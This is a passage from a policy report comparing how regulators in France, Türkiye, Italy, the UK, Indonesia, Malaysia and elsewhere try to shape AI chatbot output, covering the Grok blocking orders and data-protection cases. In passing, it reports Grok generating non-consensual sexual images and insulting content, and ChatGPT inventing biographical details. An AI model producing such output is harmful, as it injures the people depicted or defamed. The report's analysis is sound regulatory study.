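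The same amending regulation also goes much further into model behaviour. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the AI Act has had two new prohibitions since 2 December 2026, on systems that produce intimate images of people without consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements (UE) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the ban covers tools intended for this purpose, as well as general tools if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. These precautions include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. A regulator enforcing this ban would come close to passing the fourth test, because a provider could hardly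 comply without changing what its system produces.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The amending regulation also moved much of the enforcement to Brussels. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office, a part of the Commission, now has exclusive authority over systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and over systems built into very large platforms or search engines. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for police, border control and courts, but these would rarely involve an ordinary chatbot.

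The AI Office supervises ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok because each runs on its own company's models. It supervises the assistant from Mistral, a Paris company, for the same reason. Under the Digital Services Act, Arcom would be the natural supervisor of a French chatbot that searches the web and has fewer than 45 million users. But the Act's duties on smaller search engines are light, mostly requiring clear terms, a contact point and transparency reports. Arcom cannot enforce the AI Act's more relevant rules for the same chatbot.

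National authorities are left with companies that rent another company's model and, probably, with most of the publishers and campaigners who use AI content. This group is lower-profile but still important, since companion apps and "undressing" apps often build on a model that another company trained.

| Service | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Commission, with the Irish coordinator | AI Office |
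| Grok on X | Commission, with the Irish coordinator | AI Office |
| French chatbot running on its own company's model | Arcom, if it counts as a search engine or platform | AI Office |
| French companion app running on a rented model | Arcom, if users can share content publicly | French authorities |
| French news site publishing unreviewed AI text | Outside the Act, as the site publishes its own material | Probably Arcom, under the government's plan |

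The DGCCRF and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE) published the French government's plan for the last two rows on 9 September 2025 (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025). Arcom and the DGCCRF would share three of the transparency duties: disclosing chatbots, marking AI output and labelling deepfakes. Arcom alone would enforce the duty on texts about matters of public interest, while the CNIL would handle emotion recognition and biometric sorting. Arcom would also share responsibility for two existing bans, on manipulative techniques and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and for high-risk systems that affect democratic processes.

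Arcom's one exclusive task, enforcing the disclosure duty for AI-written articles, is narrow. Newspapers whose editors check these articles are exempt, so Arcom would mainly deal with publishers that let software post text unchecked. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an article on AI-Regulation.com, reports that the plan gives Arcom seven areas of AI use, against 15 for the CNIL and 14 for the DGCCRF. It counts 17 French authorities in total and warns that those sharing a task will need a clear division of labour.

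The plan required Parliament's approval. A November 2025 bill originally included the designations, but the government left them out of the final version. In early 2026, more than five months after the EU's deadline for naming authorities, Arcom's role under Article 50 was still only a proposal. Arcom can't fine anyone under that article until a law gives it the power. The September plan also predates the ban on tools for making intimate images, so it doesn't name an authority to enforce that ban. This omission is serious because the AI Office will not supervise small apps that run on rented models.

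### Arcom's preparations

Arcom has looked at generative AI mostly through its effects on the industries it already regulates. Two of its board members, Antoine Boilley and Benoît Loutrel, led a study of AI in the creative and news sectors. Torregano (2024), in *Arcom talks AI, Roch-Olivier Maistre’s latest big issue*, reports that they expected profound changes in both sectors and raised ethical and legal problems, notably over copyright. Arcom later opened an inquiry with the National Music Centre into how audiences discover music through broadcasters and online platforms. Its public consultation ran from 24 November 2025 to 19 February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Arcom and CNM closes consultation on inquiry into discovery, exhibition, and publishing* lists AI development among the activities concerned. Both projects deal with how AI affects musicians, journalists and their audiences,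 and have little to do with whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable.

Arcom's plan for 2026 to 2028 moves it closer to that kind of question. *“Disinformation,” “hate,” “systemic risks”* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes Arcom changing from a regulator of broadcast frequencies into a supervisor of platforms and public speech, while European agreement on content moderation weakens. Some of the new work is checking whether large companies comply, without the power to punish them. In July 2026, for example, Arcom published an analysis of the advert archives that very large platforms must keep (Digital Policy Alert, *Arcom analysis on the effectiveness of advertising repositories*).

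Arcom's budget and staffing limit what it can do. It has about €50 million and 378 full-time posts for all its work, from television and radio to piracy and age checks. Its president, Martin Ajdari, said in May 2026 that this was not enough to meet the expectations of Parliament and the public (Paoli-Lebailly, 2026, *France: Arcom seeks increased resources*). Arcom expects to recruit 30 more people over two years, an increase of about 8%. Its general manager, Alban de Nervaux, wants the teams that work on platforms to double within three years. One reason is the 2027 presidential election, when Arcom and other bodies will watch for foreign interference and disinformation, especially involving AI.

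Thirty recruits are too few for Arcom to test many chatbots on its own, so it is looking for technical help. In October 2026 it signed a partnership with Inria, the national computer science institute, to develop expertise on platforms and changes in broadcasting (Satellifacts, *Arcom : convention cadre avec l’Inria*, 2026). The government's AI Act plan would add a pool of specialists for all the authorities involved. The telecoms regulator, Arcep, is also looking at these products, but on grounds of access and competition. Arcep (2026) argues that AI assistants are becoming a new gateway to the internet because they select and rephrase information and give a single answer instead of a list of links.

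### Ireland, Germany and Italy

Arcom's position is weak partly because the companies behind ChatGPT, Reddit and Grok chose Ireland for their European offices. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which is also a media regulator and a Digital Services Coordinator, therefore works with the Commission on ChatGPT and Reddit (Goel, 2026, *European Commission brings ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under Digital Services Act rules*), as well as on Grok. Even so, the Commission leads on systemic risks, and Coimisiún na Meán assists it.

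In Germany, 14 state media authorities supervise private broadcasters and some online media, while the coordinator for the Digital Services Act is the Bundesnetzagentur, a separate federal agency for telecoms, energy and other networks. Italy is closer to France because its media and telecoms regulator, AGCOM, is also the coordinator. But Italy's 2025 AI law gave the main roles under the AI Act to its digital and cybersecurity agencies. France is therefore fairly typical in using its media regulator for the Digital Services Act, but more unusual in planning to give it a large share of the AI Act's transparency rules.

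### Is Arcom a junior partner?

Arcom can penalise a French television channel for what it broadcasts, and it monitors political balance on air, but neither EU law gives it comparable power over the answers of large chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its role is also limited when researchers want OpenAI's data. A French university can file its request through Arcom, which makes an initial assessment, but the Irish coordinator decides.

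A Sénat committee opinion from February 2026 discusses a bill that would have Arcom and the CNIL enforce the EU's rules on political advertising, which are meant to show people who is behind an advert and why it was aimed at them. Together with the planned powers over deepfakes, this would give Arcom some authority over how French campaigns use AI. A party that had to label every synthetic video might make fewer of them. But the video generator would work as before, so Arcom would mostly influence the people who use AI.

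Arcom has a better chance of affecting the answers themselves by supplying evidence. From January 2027, a few months before France elects a president, OpenAI has to assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks to electoral processes. Arcom knows French election law and its staff already monitor campaigns, so it is better placed than officials in Brussels or Dublin to notice that a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline or invents a candidate's criminal record. It could test for such errors, with Inria's help, and send the results to OpenAI and the Commission. OpenAI might well correct a plain factual mistake without the threat of a fine. But if the dispute were over political slant, OpenAI could defend its answers, and only the Commission could force it to change them. Judging by the Grok and Meta cases, the Commission would be unlikely to do so before the vote.

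## How RTÜK moved from television to the internet in Türkiye

Türkiye is outside the EU, so its parliament can widen RTÜK's powers over online services without having to comply with the Digital Services Act or the AI Act. Parliament has already brought on-demand services and internet broadcasters under RTÜK, and the council's president, Mehmet Daniş, now wants to license YouTube channels too. Türkiye has treated chatbots differently. When Grok's replies about President Erdoğan caused offence in 2025, a prosecutor, a court and the telecoms authority, BTK, handled the case under a separate internet law.

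### Licences for internet broadcasters

Law No. 6112 provided separate licences for terrestrial, cable and satellite transmission, none of which fit a company that sent scheduled programmes only over the internet. Under an article that parliament added in 2018 and a regulation of 2019, internet-only broadcasters and online on-demand services now need a licence from RTÜK.

A television licence is partly a way to share out a limited number of frequencies. Web addresses don't run out, so an internet licence is mainly a means of supervision. RTÜK also supervises foreign companies. In August 2026 it imposed maximum fines on HBO Max, Prime Video, Netflix and Disney+ and ordered them to remove content from their catalogues, according to Haberler's *RTÜK'ten Dijital Platformlara Yaptırım* (2026).

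The 2018 article covers only platforms dedicated to such programmes, so it is hard to apply to a general video site that mixes news with cooking tips and school concerts. It is even harder to apply to a chatbot that mostly writes text.

### Daniş's plan for YouTube

On 23 July 2026 Daniş appeared before a parliamentary committee investigating attacks at schools in Şanlıurfa and Kahramanmaraş. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish media watchdog plans to license YouTube channels* (2026) reports that he called for licences for channels that regularly carry news, discussion programmes, analysis or street interviews. RTÜK would collect 1.5% of their broadcast revenue, which is 60,000 lira a year for a channel earning 4 million lira. Most channels would therefore probably worry less about the charge than about losing the licence.

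Citing disinformation and insults, Daniş wants RTÜK to treat street interviews as a form of public broadcasting, subject to journalistic ethics, rather than as social media content. The people who publish these videos would then answer to RTÜK as broadcasters, even if the videos didn't change.

Some of his other proposals are more relevant to the committee's subject. According to DHA's *RTÜK Başkanı Daniş*, he also described new age ratings of 10+ and 16+, and written warnings about suicide and discrimination for on-demand services. These could plausibly help protect children, but it is much less clear how licensing political discussion would prevent a school attack.

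Press reports make the licensing plan sound more settled than Daniş did. Özenen (2026), in *RTÜK’ten YouTube'a ve sosyal medyaya sert denetim sinyali*, wrote that Daniş had announced a licence requirement. Haber's *'YouTube gibi kuruluşları lisanslamamız gerekiyor'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the legislation needed renewing and that RTÜK should license news and broadcasting organisations "like YouTube" if possible. This was a request to parliament, and who would hold the licence is somewhat unclear. Özenen took him to mean individual channels, while Hürriyet Daily News mentions both channels and platforms.

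Licensing a YouTube channel is a modest extension of television regulation, because somebody runs the channel and chooses its videos. Licensing YouTube itself would have RTÜK supervise a company whose software ranks and recommends other people's videos. That would weaken the link between a licence and a human editor, and make it easier to argue for licensing an AI service, whose software writes the content.

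No bill to license YouTube channels appears to have reached parliament by early November. Daniş told the state news agency on 8 November that legislation on internet media was still being prepared and that RTÜK would receive new duties (Anadolu Ajansı's *RTÜK, günlük 19 bin 200 saat konuşmayı analiz edebilen yapay zeka sistemiyle*).

A separate draft, on fines, has advanced slightly further. Sabah (2026), a newspaper that had campaigned for tougher penalties on streaming platforms, reported on 6 November that RTÜK had sent the draft to the parliamentary group of the ruling AK Party. The next day, Sabah's *Dijital platformlara yeni yaptırım* (2026) reported that RTÜK had sent it in the previous legislative year, so the party had had the draft for more than a month.

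RTÜK's fines depend on a month's advertising and other commercial revenue. A platform funded by subscriptions may declare little or no such revenue, in which case it pays only a small fixed sum. The draft would let RTÜK count subscription income from Türkiye as well.

If a service earns 300 million lira a month from Turkish subscribers and 2 million from advertising, a 5% fine would be 100,000 lira when based on advertising alone and 15.1 million when based on both. Many chatbots also earn most of their revenue from subscriptions, so if RTÜK ever gained authority over them, the change to include subscription revenue would determine whether its fines were large enough for their operators to notice.

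### What Via+ could monitor

The Via+ system will flag possible breaches for RTÜK's experts and is meant to monitor more than 800 channels on six satellites at once. It checks pictures as well as sound and can translate speech into 12 languages. The project is in the presidency's investment programme for 2027, and Daniş calls it a "steel dome" for the media, after the Turkish air defence project.

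Via+'s published capacity closely matches what monitoring television requires. Eight hundred channels broadcasting for 24 hours produce 19,200 hours of material, exactly the amount of speech that Via+ can analyse in a day. Daniş also gives a figure of more than 300 million video frames, but does not expressly say that this is per day. If it is, Via+ would examine about 4.3 frames per second of broadcast. Television in Türkiye runs at 25 frames a second, so this is roughly one frame in six, which is plenty for finding a cigarette or a knife in a scene.

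If the 800 channels use all 19,200 hours, Via+ has no capacity left for the internet media it is also meant to track. RTÜK could check some channels for only part of the day, or the figures may describe only the satellite part of the system. Either way, the figures are not evidence that RTÜK can monitor YouTube as thoroughly as television, let alone every social network.

More computing power would not let Via+ monitor private conversations with a chatbot, because Via+ works on material that anyone can receive and a chatbot's reply travels only between the provider and one user. RTÜK would see the reply only if the user published it, the provider handed it over or RTÜK's staff asked the chatbot the same question. Ofcom's researchers already run tests of that last kind on online services, but Hürriyet Daily News and Anadolu Ajansı describe nothing similar for Via+.

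RTÜK can influence licence holders by suggesting what to broadcast, as well as by catching breaches. Daniş told Anadolu Ajansı that he was discussing "value placement" with broadcasters, an idea that came up at a meeting with the National Security Council's General Secretariat. Dramas, news and entertainment programmes would help spread messages about violence against women and the protection of children and families. RTÜK's power to suspend programmes puts it in a strong position to suggest what they should contain, though few people would object to these particular messages. It has no such relationship with chatbot providers.

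### The orders against Grok

The law that Turkish authorities have used against AI output is Law No. 5651, a 2007 law on internet content and crimes committed through it. It allows courts to order content removed or access to it blocked. BTK is responsible for enforcing these orders.

In July 2025 Grok produced replies that the authorities considered insulting to Erdoğan, to the republic's founder Atatürk, and to religious values. The Ankara chief prosecutor began proceedings without waiting for a complaint and asked a criminal court for an access ban. The court agreed and sent its order to BTK, according to the prosecutor's statement in bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) identifies the court as Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace.

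People Matters' *Turkish court blocks Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* calls the court order a full ban on the chatbot, but Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) says the court blocked only some content. The cyber law scholar Yaman Akdeniz spoke of about 50 posts, which supports the narrower account. The prosecutor's office described the order as Türkiye's first ban on content from an AI tool.

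A second order, against Grok's account on X, followed within about two months. It rested on Article 8/A of the same law, which covers national security and public order. EngelliWeb, a project that tracks internet bans in Türkiye, made the order public. Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*, reported on 11 September that nobody yet knew which court had issued it. X had not carried out the order when bianet published *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. The order would have stopped people in Türkiye from getting public replies by mentioning Grok in a post, but they could still have used the chatbot built into X.

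Both orders were against content Grok had published or the account that published it, and neither required xAI to change the model. xAI may have corrected Grok's behaviour anyway, but Grok was also facing criticism around the world in July, including for antisemitic content and praise of Hitler, so any change that followed would be hard to attribute to an Ankara court. The courts and BTK therefore had reach, a standard and a sanction, but there is no clear evidence of the changed behaviour that the fourth test requires.

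### Why the internet law fits chatbots badly

Muhammed Furkan Akıncı, a specialist in information technology law at Boğaziçi University, explains why orders of this kind reach only published posts. *Üretken Yapay Zekâ ve Aracı Sorumluluk Rejimi* (Akıncı, 2026) argues that Law No. 5651 assumes a stored item, such as a video or a comment, that somebody else supplied. The hosting company takes the item down once it learns that it is unlawful. A language model has no such item to remove, because it composes a new reply from its trained parameters each time, so the next user may get the same falsehood in different words.

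Akıncı therefore separates the functions of an AI service. The hosting rules can work much as they do for a social network when the service stores users' material and makes it available to others, but they do not work when the model generates a reply. It is difficult to remove the influence of one piece of training data from a finished model, so developers mostly reduce unwanted output through further training and filters.

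A court could still order a block on the whole service, so the existing law has more force than this analysis may suggest, but it lacks a precise remedy. If a chatbot repeatedly said that a Turkish accountant had embezzled money, a judge could order the removal of a published copy of the answer, but the chatbot could still repeat the claim. A block would protect the accountant, but it would also cut off everyone in the country who used the service for something else.

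The accountant would also face a procedural problem. In October 2023 the Constitutional Court annulled Article 9 of the law, which had let people complain about violations of personal rights. One of the court's main objections was that the article had no graduated measures. Akıncı proposes rebuilding the procedure with reasoned decisions and a right of reply for the other side, and adding measures aimed at how a system behaves. Responsibility would fall on whichever company had the knowledge and control to fix the problem. If a chatbot runs on a rented model, the provider might be responsible for a missing filter and the developer for a fault in training.

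### What the November 2025 draft would require

On 7 November 2025 parliament received a draft law that would address AI-generated content by amending five existing laws. The table draws on summaries by two law firms, Gide's *Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content* and Moroglu Arseven's *Draft Law Proposing Amendments To Certain Laws Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Law to be amended | Main requirement | Consequence of a breach |
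|---|---|---|
| Internet law (No. 5651) | Block AI content that violates personal rights or threatens public security within six hours; label deepfakes | For missing labels, a fine of 500,000 to 5 million lira, and blocking if breaches are systematic |
| Electronic communications law | Obey BTK's emergency blocking orders on content affecting public order or election security | Fine of up to 10 million lira |
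| Cybersecurity law | Keep training data auditable, verify content and limit "hallucinations" (plausible but false output) | Fine of up to 5 million lira, or temporary suspension in serious cases |
| Data protection law | Use training data that is anonymous, non-discriminatory and legitimate | Counts as a breach of data security |
| Criminal code | Users must not direct an AI system to insult someone | User liable as the offender; heavier penalty for a developer whose design or training made it possible |

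Some of these rules would affect the model itself. Content providers and AI developers would share responsibility for meeting the six-hour deadline. A developer could not reliably meet it by retraining a model, so it would need filters ready in advance. The rule on insults could have a greater effect on the model, because a developer could reduce its risk by training the model to refuse jokes and harsh criticism about named people. The model would then probably refuse plenty of lawful political satire too.

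The duty to limit hallucinations has a different weakness. Every language model sometimes gets facts wrong, so the authorities would have to decide how much error is acceptable. Because the duty is broad and sets no clear threshold, it would give them a great deal of discretion, much as the rule on national and moral values does in broadcasting.

The fines are small for a large AI company. At the July 2026 exchange rate, 10 million lira was worth about $210,000. Blocking and suspension would be more serious. BTK would control the emergency blocking power and impose the fines for missing labels. The draft does not amend Law No. 6112, and neither law firm mentions any role for RTÜK.

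The draft does not appear to have become law, since the Justice Ministry was still considering compulsory AI labels a year after the draft was submitted. It was considering them for the planned 13th Judicial Reform Package, along with a separate offence of making fake images or recordings of people without their consent (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content*). The lawyer Oğuz Demir supports the separate offence because prosecutors would not have to wait until someone used a fake in another crime (Erdoğan, 2026, *Adalet Bakanlığı devrede! Sahte görüntüye gerçek ceza yolda*). The package may also cover age limits for AI tools, although these would be hard to enforce on services based abroad.

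### RTÜK or BTK?

RTÜK's history gives some reason to expect it to move into AI. Parliament has extended its remit from television to catalogues and then to internet-only channels, and Daniş expects more duties to follow. Certain AI products would fit the licensing system quite well. For example, a company might run a YouTube channel on which a synthetic presenter reads a daily bulletin written by a language model. Anyone can watch the bulletin, every viewer sees the same one, and someone at the company decides to publish it. If the YouTube plan became law, the company would presumably need a licence, just as it would with a human presenter.

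An app that generated a different news video for each user would be harder to classify. The company behind it would offer the app to the public, but each video would have one viewer and nobody at the company would have seen it. RTÜK could argue that the company exercises editorial control through its instructions to the model. The company could reply that the Turkish definition requires control over the selection of programmes in a schedule or catalogue, and that its app has neither. RTÜK would have an even weaker argument for a chatbot that answers typed questions about the news, because it produces no programme.

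If RTÜK did license such a news app, it could influence the app's output directly. The company would probably add instructions or filters to avoid subjects that had led to penalties. These would apply only to that app, so a general chatbot running on the same model could still discuss those subjects.

The evidence suggests that BTK and the courts are more likely than RTÜK to regulate general chatbots. They handled both Grok orders, and the November 2025 draft would give BTK new powers over AI content without changing RTÜK's law. The data protection authority is the more natural supervisor of training data and conversation records, and the Justice Ministry is treating deepfakes as a criminal law matter. Daniş's remarks about new duties are too vague to outweigh this evidence, particularly as his concrete proposals concern channels and streaming platforms.

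Parliament could also give the work to a new body. In September 2026 Fatih Dönmez, who chairs its AI research commission, proposed a Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Authority and a national AI security strategy, according to Son Dakika's *'Yapay zeka durdurulsun' tartışmalarına TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez de dahil* (2026). He said the aim was to strengthen oversight, not to slow the technology. A new authority would take years to build the staff and experience that RTÜK and BTK already have, so it might well leave video to RTÜK and blocking to BTK at first.

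RTÜK's authority over AI content will depend more on the wording of any bill on internet media than on whether the bill mentions AI. If parliament only adds YouTube channels to Law No. 6112, RTÜK will gain authority over AI-made programmes and little else. If it also drops the requirement that a media service offer programmes to the public under someone's editorial responsibility, RTÜK could also start to claim authority over chatbots' private answers.

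## Other authorities that already limit what AI systems produce

In Türkiye, the courts and BTK acted against Grok before RTÜK had any clear power to do so. In other countries too, data protection authorities and communications ministries have often confronted AI companies first. Other regulators can still act, as in the UK, where Ofcom and the data protection regulator are both investigating Grok-related complaints. But once a company has added filters or age checks to satisfy one authority, a media regulator has less left to change.

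### Italy's data protection orders

Data protection law reaches chatbots more easily than online safety law does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU and process their personal data, whether or not their chatbots search the web or have a sharing button. Chatbot companies process personal data when they train models on web pages that mention real people and when users type in details about themselves. An order to stop processing data about people in one country works much like a ban, because a company can hardly keep serving them without processing their data.

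Italy's authority, the Garante, quickly used this power. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order against processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended access in Italy, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and gave OpenAI a list of required measures. Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age verification. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily, which seems right given how soon they followed the ban.

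The later fine had much less effect. In November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month media campaign. *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), by OpenAI's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, describes the campaign as being about AI model training. A court in Rome annulled both penalties in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the case had moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI had a recognised Irish subsidiary by the time of the Garante's decision. Arcom has the same difficulty under the Digital Services Act, where complaints about companies based in Dublin also end up with an Irish authority.

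The Garante had acted even earlier against Replika, an app that lets people create a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner, blocking it in February 2023. In May 2025, the Garante's press release *AI* announced a €5 million fine on Luka, the American company behind the app, and a new inquiry into how the underlying model was trained. At the time of the block, Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no way to check users' ages. It later added an age check, which the Garante found inadequate. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* explains that a user could get past the check by giving a false age over 18 and then editing the profile. Luka had 30 days to fix the age check and its privacy policy. An appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine.

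The Garante acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within three days. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two companies that run the chatbot for information. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market or planned to, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that people who had already registered could still use the service. The Garante therefore treated DeepSeek as serving people in Italy and ordered the companies to stop processing those people's data immediately. The breaches listed in the order included an inadequate privacy policy, storage of data in China without the required safeguards, and failure to appoint a representative. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

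These orders changed who could use the chatbots and what companies had to tell their users, but they had much less effect on the chatbots' answers. DeepSeek withdrew its app, which does not satisfy the fourth test, and ChatGPT's privacy notice and age check did not change its replies to adults.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which could affect the answers themselves. A security researcher complained to the Polish authority about biographical details that ChatGPT had made up, and the campaign group noyb filed an accuracy complaint in Austria in April 2024. Neither complaint had led to a published enforcement decision by March 2026. Correcting such errors would be technically difficult because, as Akıncı points out in the Turkish context, a model has no stored answer to delete.

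Ireland's Data Protection Commission has achieved more by negotiating and going to court. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train language models on public posts by adults in Europe. Meta resumed almost a year later with new safeguards, including filtering of the model's output. In August 2024 the Commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Meta's output filtering comes closer to passing the fourth test than any other change that data protection authorities have obtained.

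### The UK Information Commissioner and Grok

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened formal investigations into X's provider and xAI on 3 February 2026, the same day that Ofcom explained why it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok. The ICO (2026) is examining whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A photograph of a real person is personal data, so data protection law applies even if the user who makes a fake from it never shares the result. *X marks the spot* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls this "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path".

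The investigation covers Grok's technical design as well as its paperwork. If the ICO finds a breach, it can issue an enforcement notice, which could presumably require xAI to change how the image tool handles photographs of real people. It can also impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with £2 billion in turnover, the maximum would be £80 million. The Online Safety Act allows fines of a higher percentage.

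Even so, data protection law is a poor substitute for rules on content. It can deal with a sexual image of a real woman because the image contains her personal data. If a chatbot gives a teenager instructions for self-harm, the instructions contain no personal data. The ICO could look at how the company uses the teenager's messages, or whether it should have been processing a child's data at all, but it would have a much weaker basis for objecting to the instructions themselves. Terrorist propaganda and invented voting dates raise the same problem.

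Most of the ICO's other work on AI deals with data handling. In October, Poireault (2026) reported in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that ten companies had changed their practices or promised to, for example by giving clearer information or assessing their safeguards more rigorously. The ten include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, which had told the Garante less than two years earlier that the GDPR did not apply to it. xAI is not among the ten companies. The ICO confirmed that the Grok investigations existed but announced no findings.

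The next month Meta launched Muse, an AI agent, in the UK. Before the launch, the ICO had told Meta that people must be able to understand and control how the product uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Such early contact could give the ICO some say in how products work before anyone complains about them. Ofcom has no comparable arrangement with a chatbot company. The ICO's priorities now include the growing personalisation of chatbots, including companion chatbots, which overlaps with Ofcom's interest in companion apps. The two regulators coordinate through a joint forum.

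### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Indonesia's communications ministry temporarily banned Grok on 10 January 2026 over sexual images made without consent, according to Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk's Grok under conditional approval* (2026). The ministry did not need a long investigation or a fine to do this. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) describes Indonesia as the first country to deny access to the tool. Türkiye's 2025 order covered only particular posts.

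The ministry announced on 1 February that it was conditionally restoring access. X Corp had sent the minister a letter promising to comply with Indonesian law and describing several layers of measures against misuse, including restrictions on certain features. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of monitoring digital services, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" in Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. The ministry could review the arrangement at any time.

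This is fairly good evidence that a block can influence an AI service, because the company set out its measures to regain access, but it is weaker evidence that the block caused those measures. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that X Corp said it had already implemented them. X had announced limits on image editing in mid-January, when it was also under pressure from Ofcom and other authorities. The ministry may have obtained little more than a written account of what X was doing anyway, although the threat of another block gives X a reason to keep doing it.

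Malaysia also blocked Grok in January. Hürriyet Daily News' *Indonesia lets Grok back online under tight supervision* names Indonesia and Malaysia as the first countries to do so. The Malaysian case is more relevant to media regulators because the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) regulates broadcasting as well as telecoms and online services. In Indonesia, a separate commission regulates broadcast content, while the ministry controls access to websites and apps.

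MCMC's online role has grown since the block. Two codes under Malaysia's Online Safety Act, on child protection and risk mitigation, took effect on 1 June. They make social media and messaging platforms more responsible for reducing harmful content before anyone reports it, according to Aliran's *Can Malaysia's new online safety rules change platform behaviour?* (2026). Licensed platforms must also give MCMC their online safety plans by 28 December, according to The Star's *Licensed platform service providers must submit online safety plans by Dec 28* (2026). These system-level duties are much like those Ofcom enforces. The government also wants laws to make chatbots safe for children, but Kamarulzaman cautions in *Govt wants laws to make AI chatbots safe for kids* (2026) that effective safeguards are still a technical challenge.

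MCMC has also approached an AI developer over political content. In September, Anthropic reported that someone had used its Claude models to run an influence service aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. The service used about 1,000 fake accounts on X, an invented news outlet and fabricated dossiers. MCMC asked Anthropic for details and will decide whether to take legal action after reviewing them, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026). Anthropic had disabled the account behind the service before MCMC asked. The request nevertheless meant that a broadcasting regulator was questioning the model's developer as well as supervising the platforms where the posts appeared.

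### Online safety commissioners, AI laws and consumer lawsuits

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is separate from the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which licenses broadcasters. The commissioner enforces industry codes meant to keep children away from sexual and self-harm material. Ofcom's Novi case involves similar subject matter, but the Australian codes expressly cover AI companion chatbots.

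China goes much further in controlling output. Its main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under rules from 2023, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. The law can therefore directly require changes to a model's behaviour, and it covers political speech that would be lawful in most of the other countries discussed here. China has a separate administration for radio and television, so even there the broadcasting regulator is not the main authority over AI content.

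South Korea's science ministry oversees a general AI law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires that people be told when they are dealing with generative AI and that its output be labelled. A separate commission regulates broadcasting, so a broadcaster that uses AI may have to deal with one authority about its programmes and another about the technology, as in France.

In the United States, two state attorneys general sued Elon Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, arguing that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when designing and launching Grok, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). This approach treats the image tool as a badly designed product. The suit needs no licence, broadcasting code or definition of a search engine, but it could take years, and an American judgment would not bind xAI elsewhere.

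| Country | Body | Origin | Power over output | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Garante | Privacy | Can stop a service processing Italians' data | Fined Replika's owner, May 2025; lost the ChatGPT case in court, March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | ICO | Privacy | Can order safeguards for personal data, and fine | Agreed monitoring of Muse with Meta, November 2026; Grok cases announced in February |
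| Indonesia | Communications ministry | Telecoms and internet | Can block a service and set conditions for its return | Restored Grok on conditions, February 2026 |
| Malaysia | MCMC | Telecoms and broadcasting | Can restrict access; supervises platforms | Sought details from Anthropic, reported November 2026 |
| Australia | eSafety Commissioner | Online safety | Enforces codes on material harmful to children | Extended codes to AI companions |
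| China | Cyberspace Administration | Internet | Assesses services before launch; can require correction of models | Has required filing since 2023 |
| South Korea | Science ministry | Technology policy | Enforces labelling and transparency | AI law in force since January 2026 |

### When a media regulator gets the task

MCMC and Ofcom are the clearest examples of broadcasting regulators that are also becoming involved with AI companies. Both already had an online safety mandate, and neither Malaysia nor the UK had a separate AI regulator. The scandal over Grok's sexual images, some of them of children, also put pressure on both governments to act.

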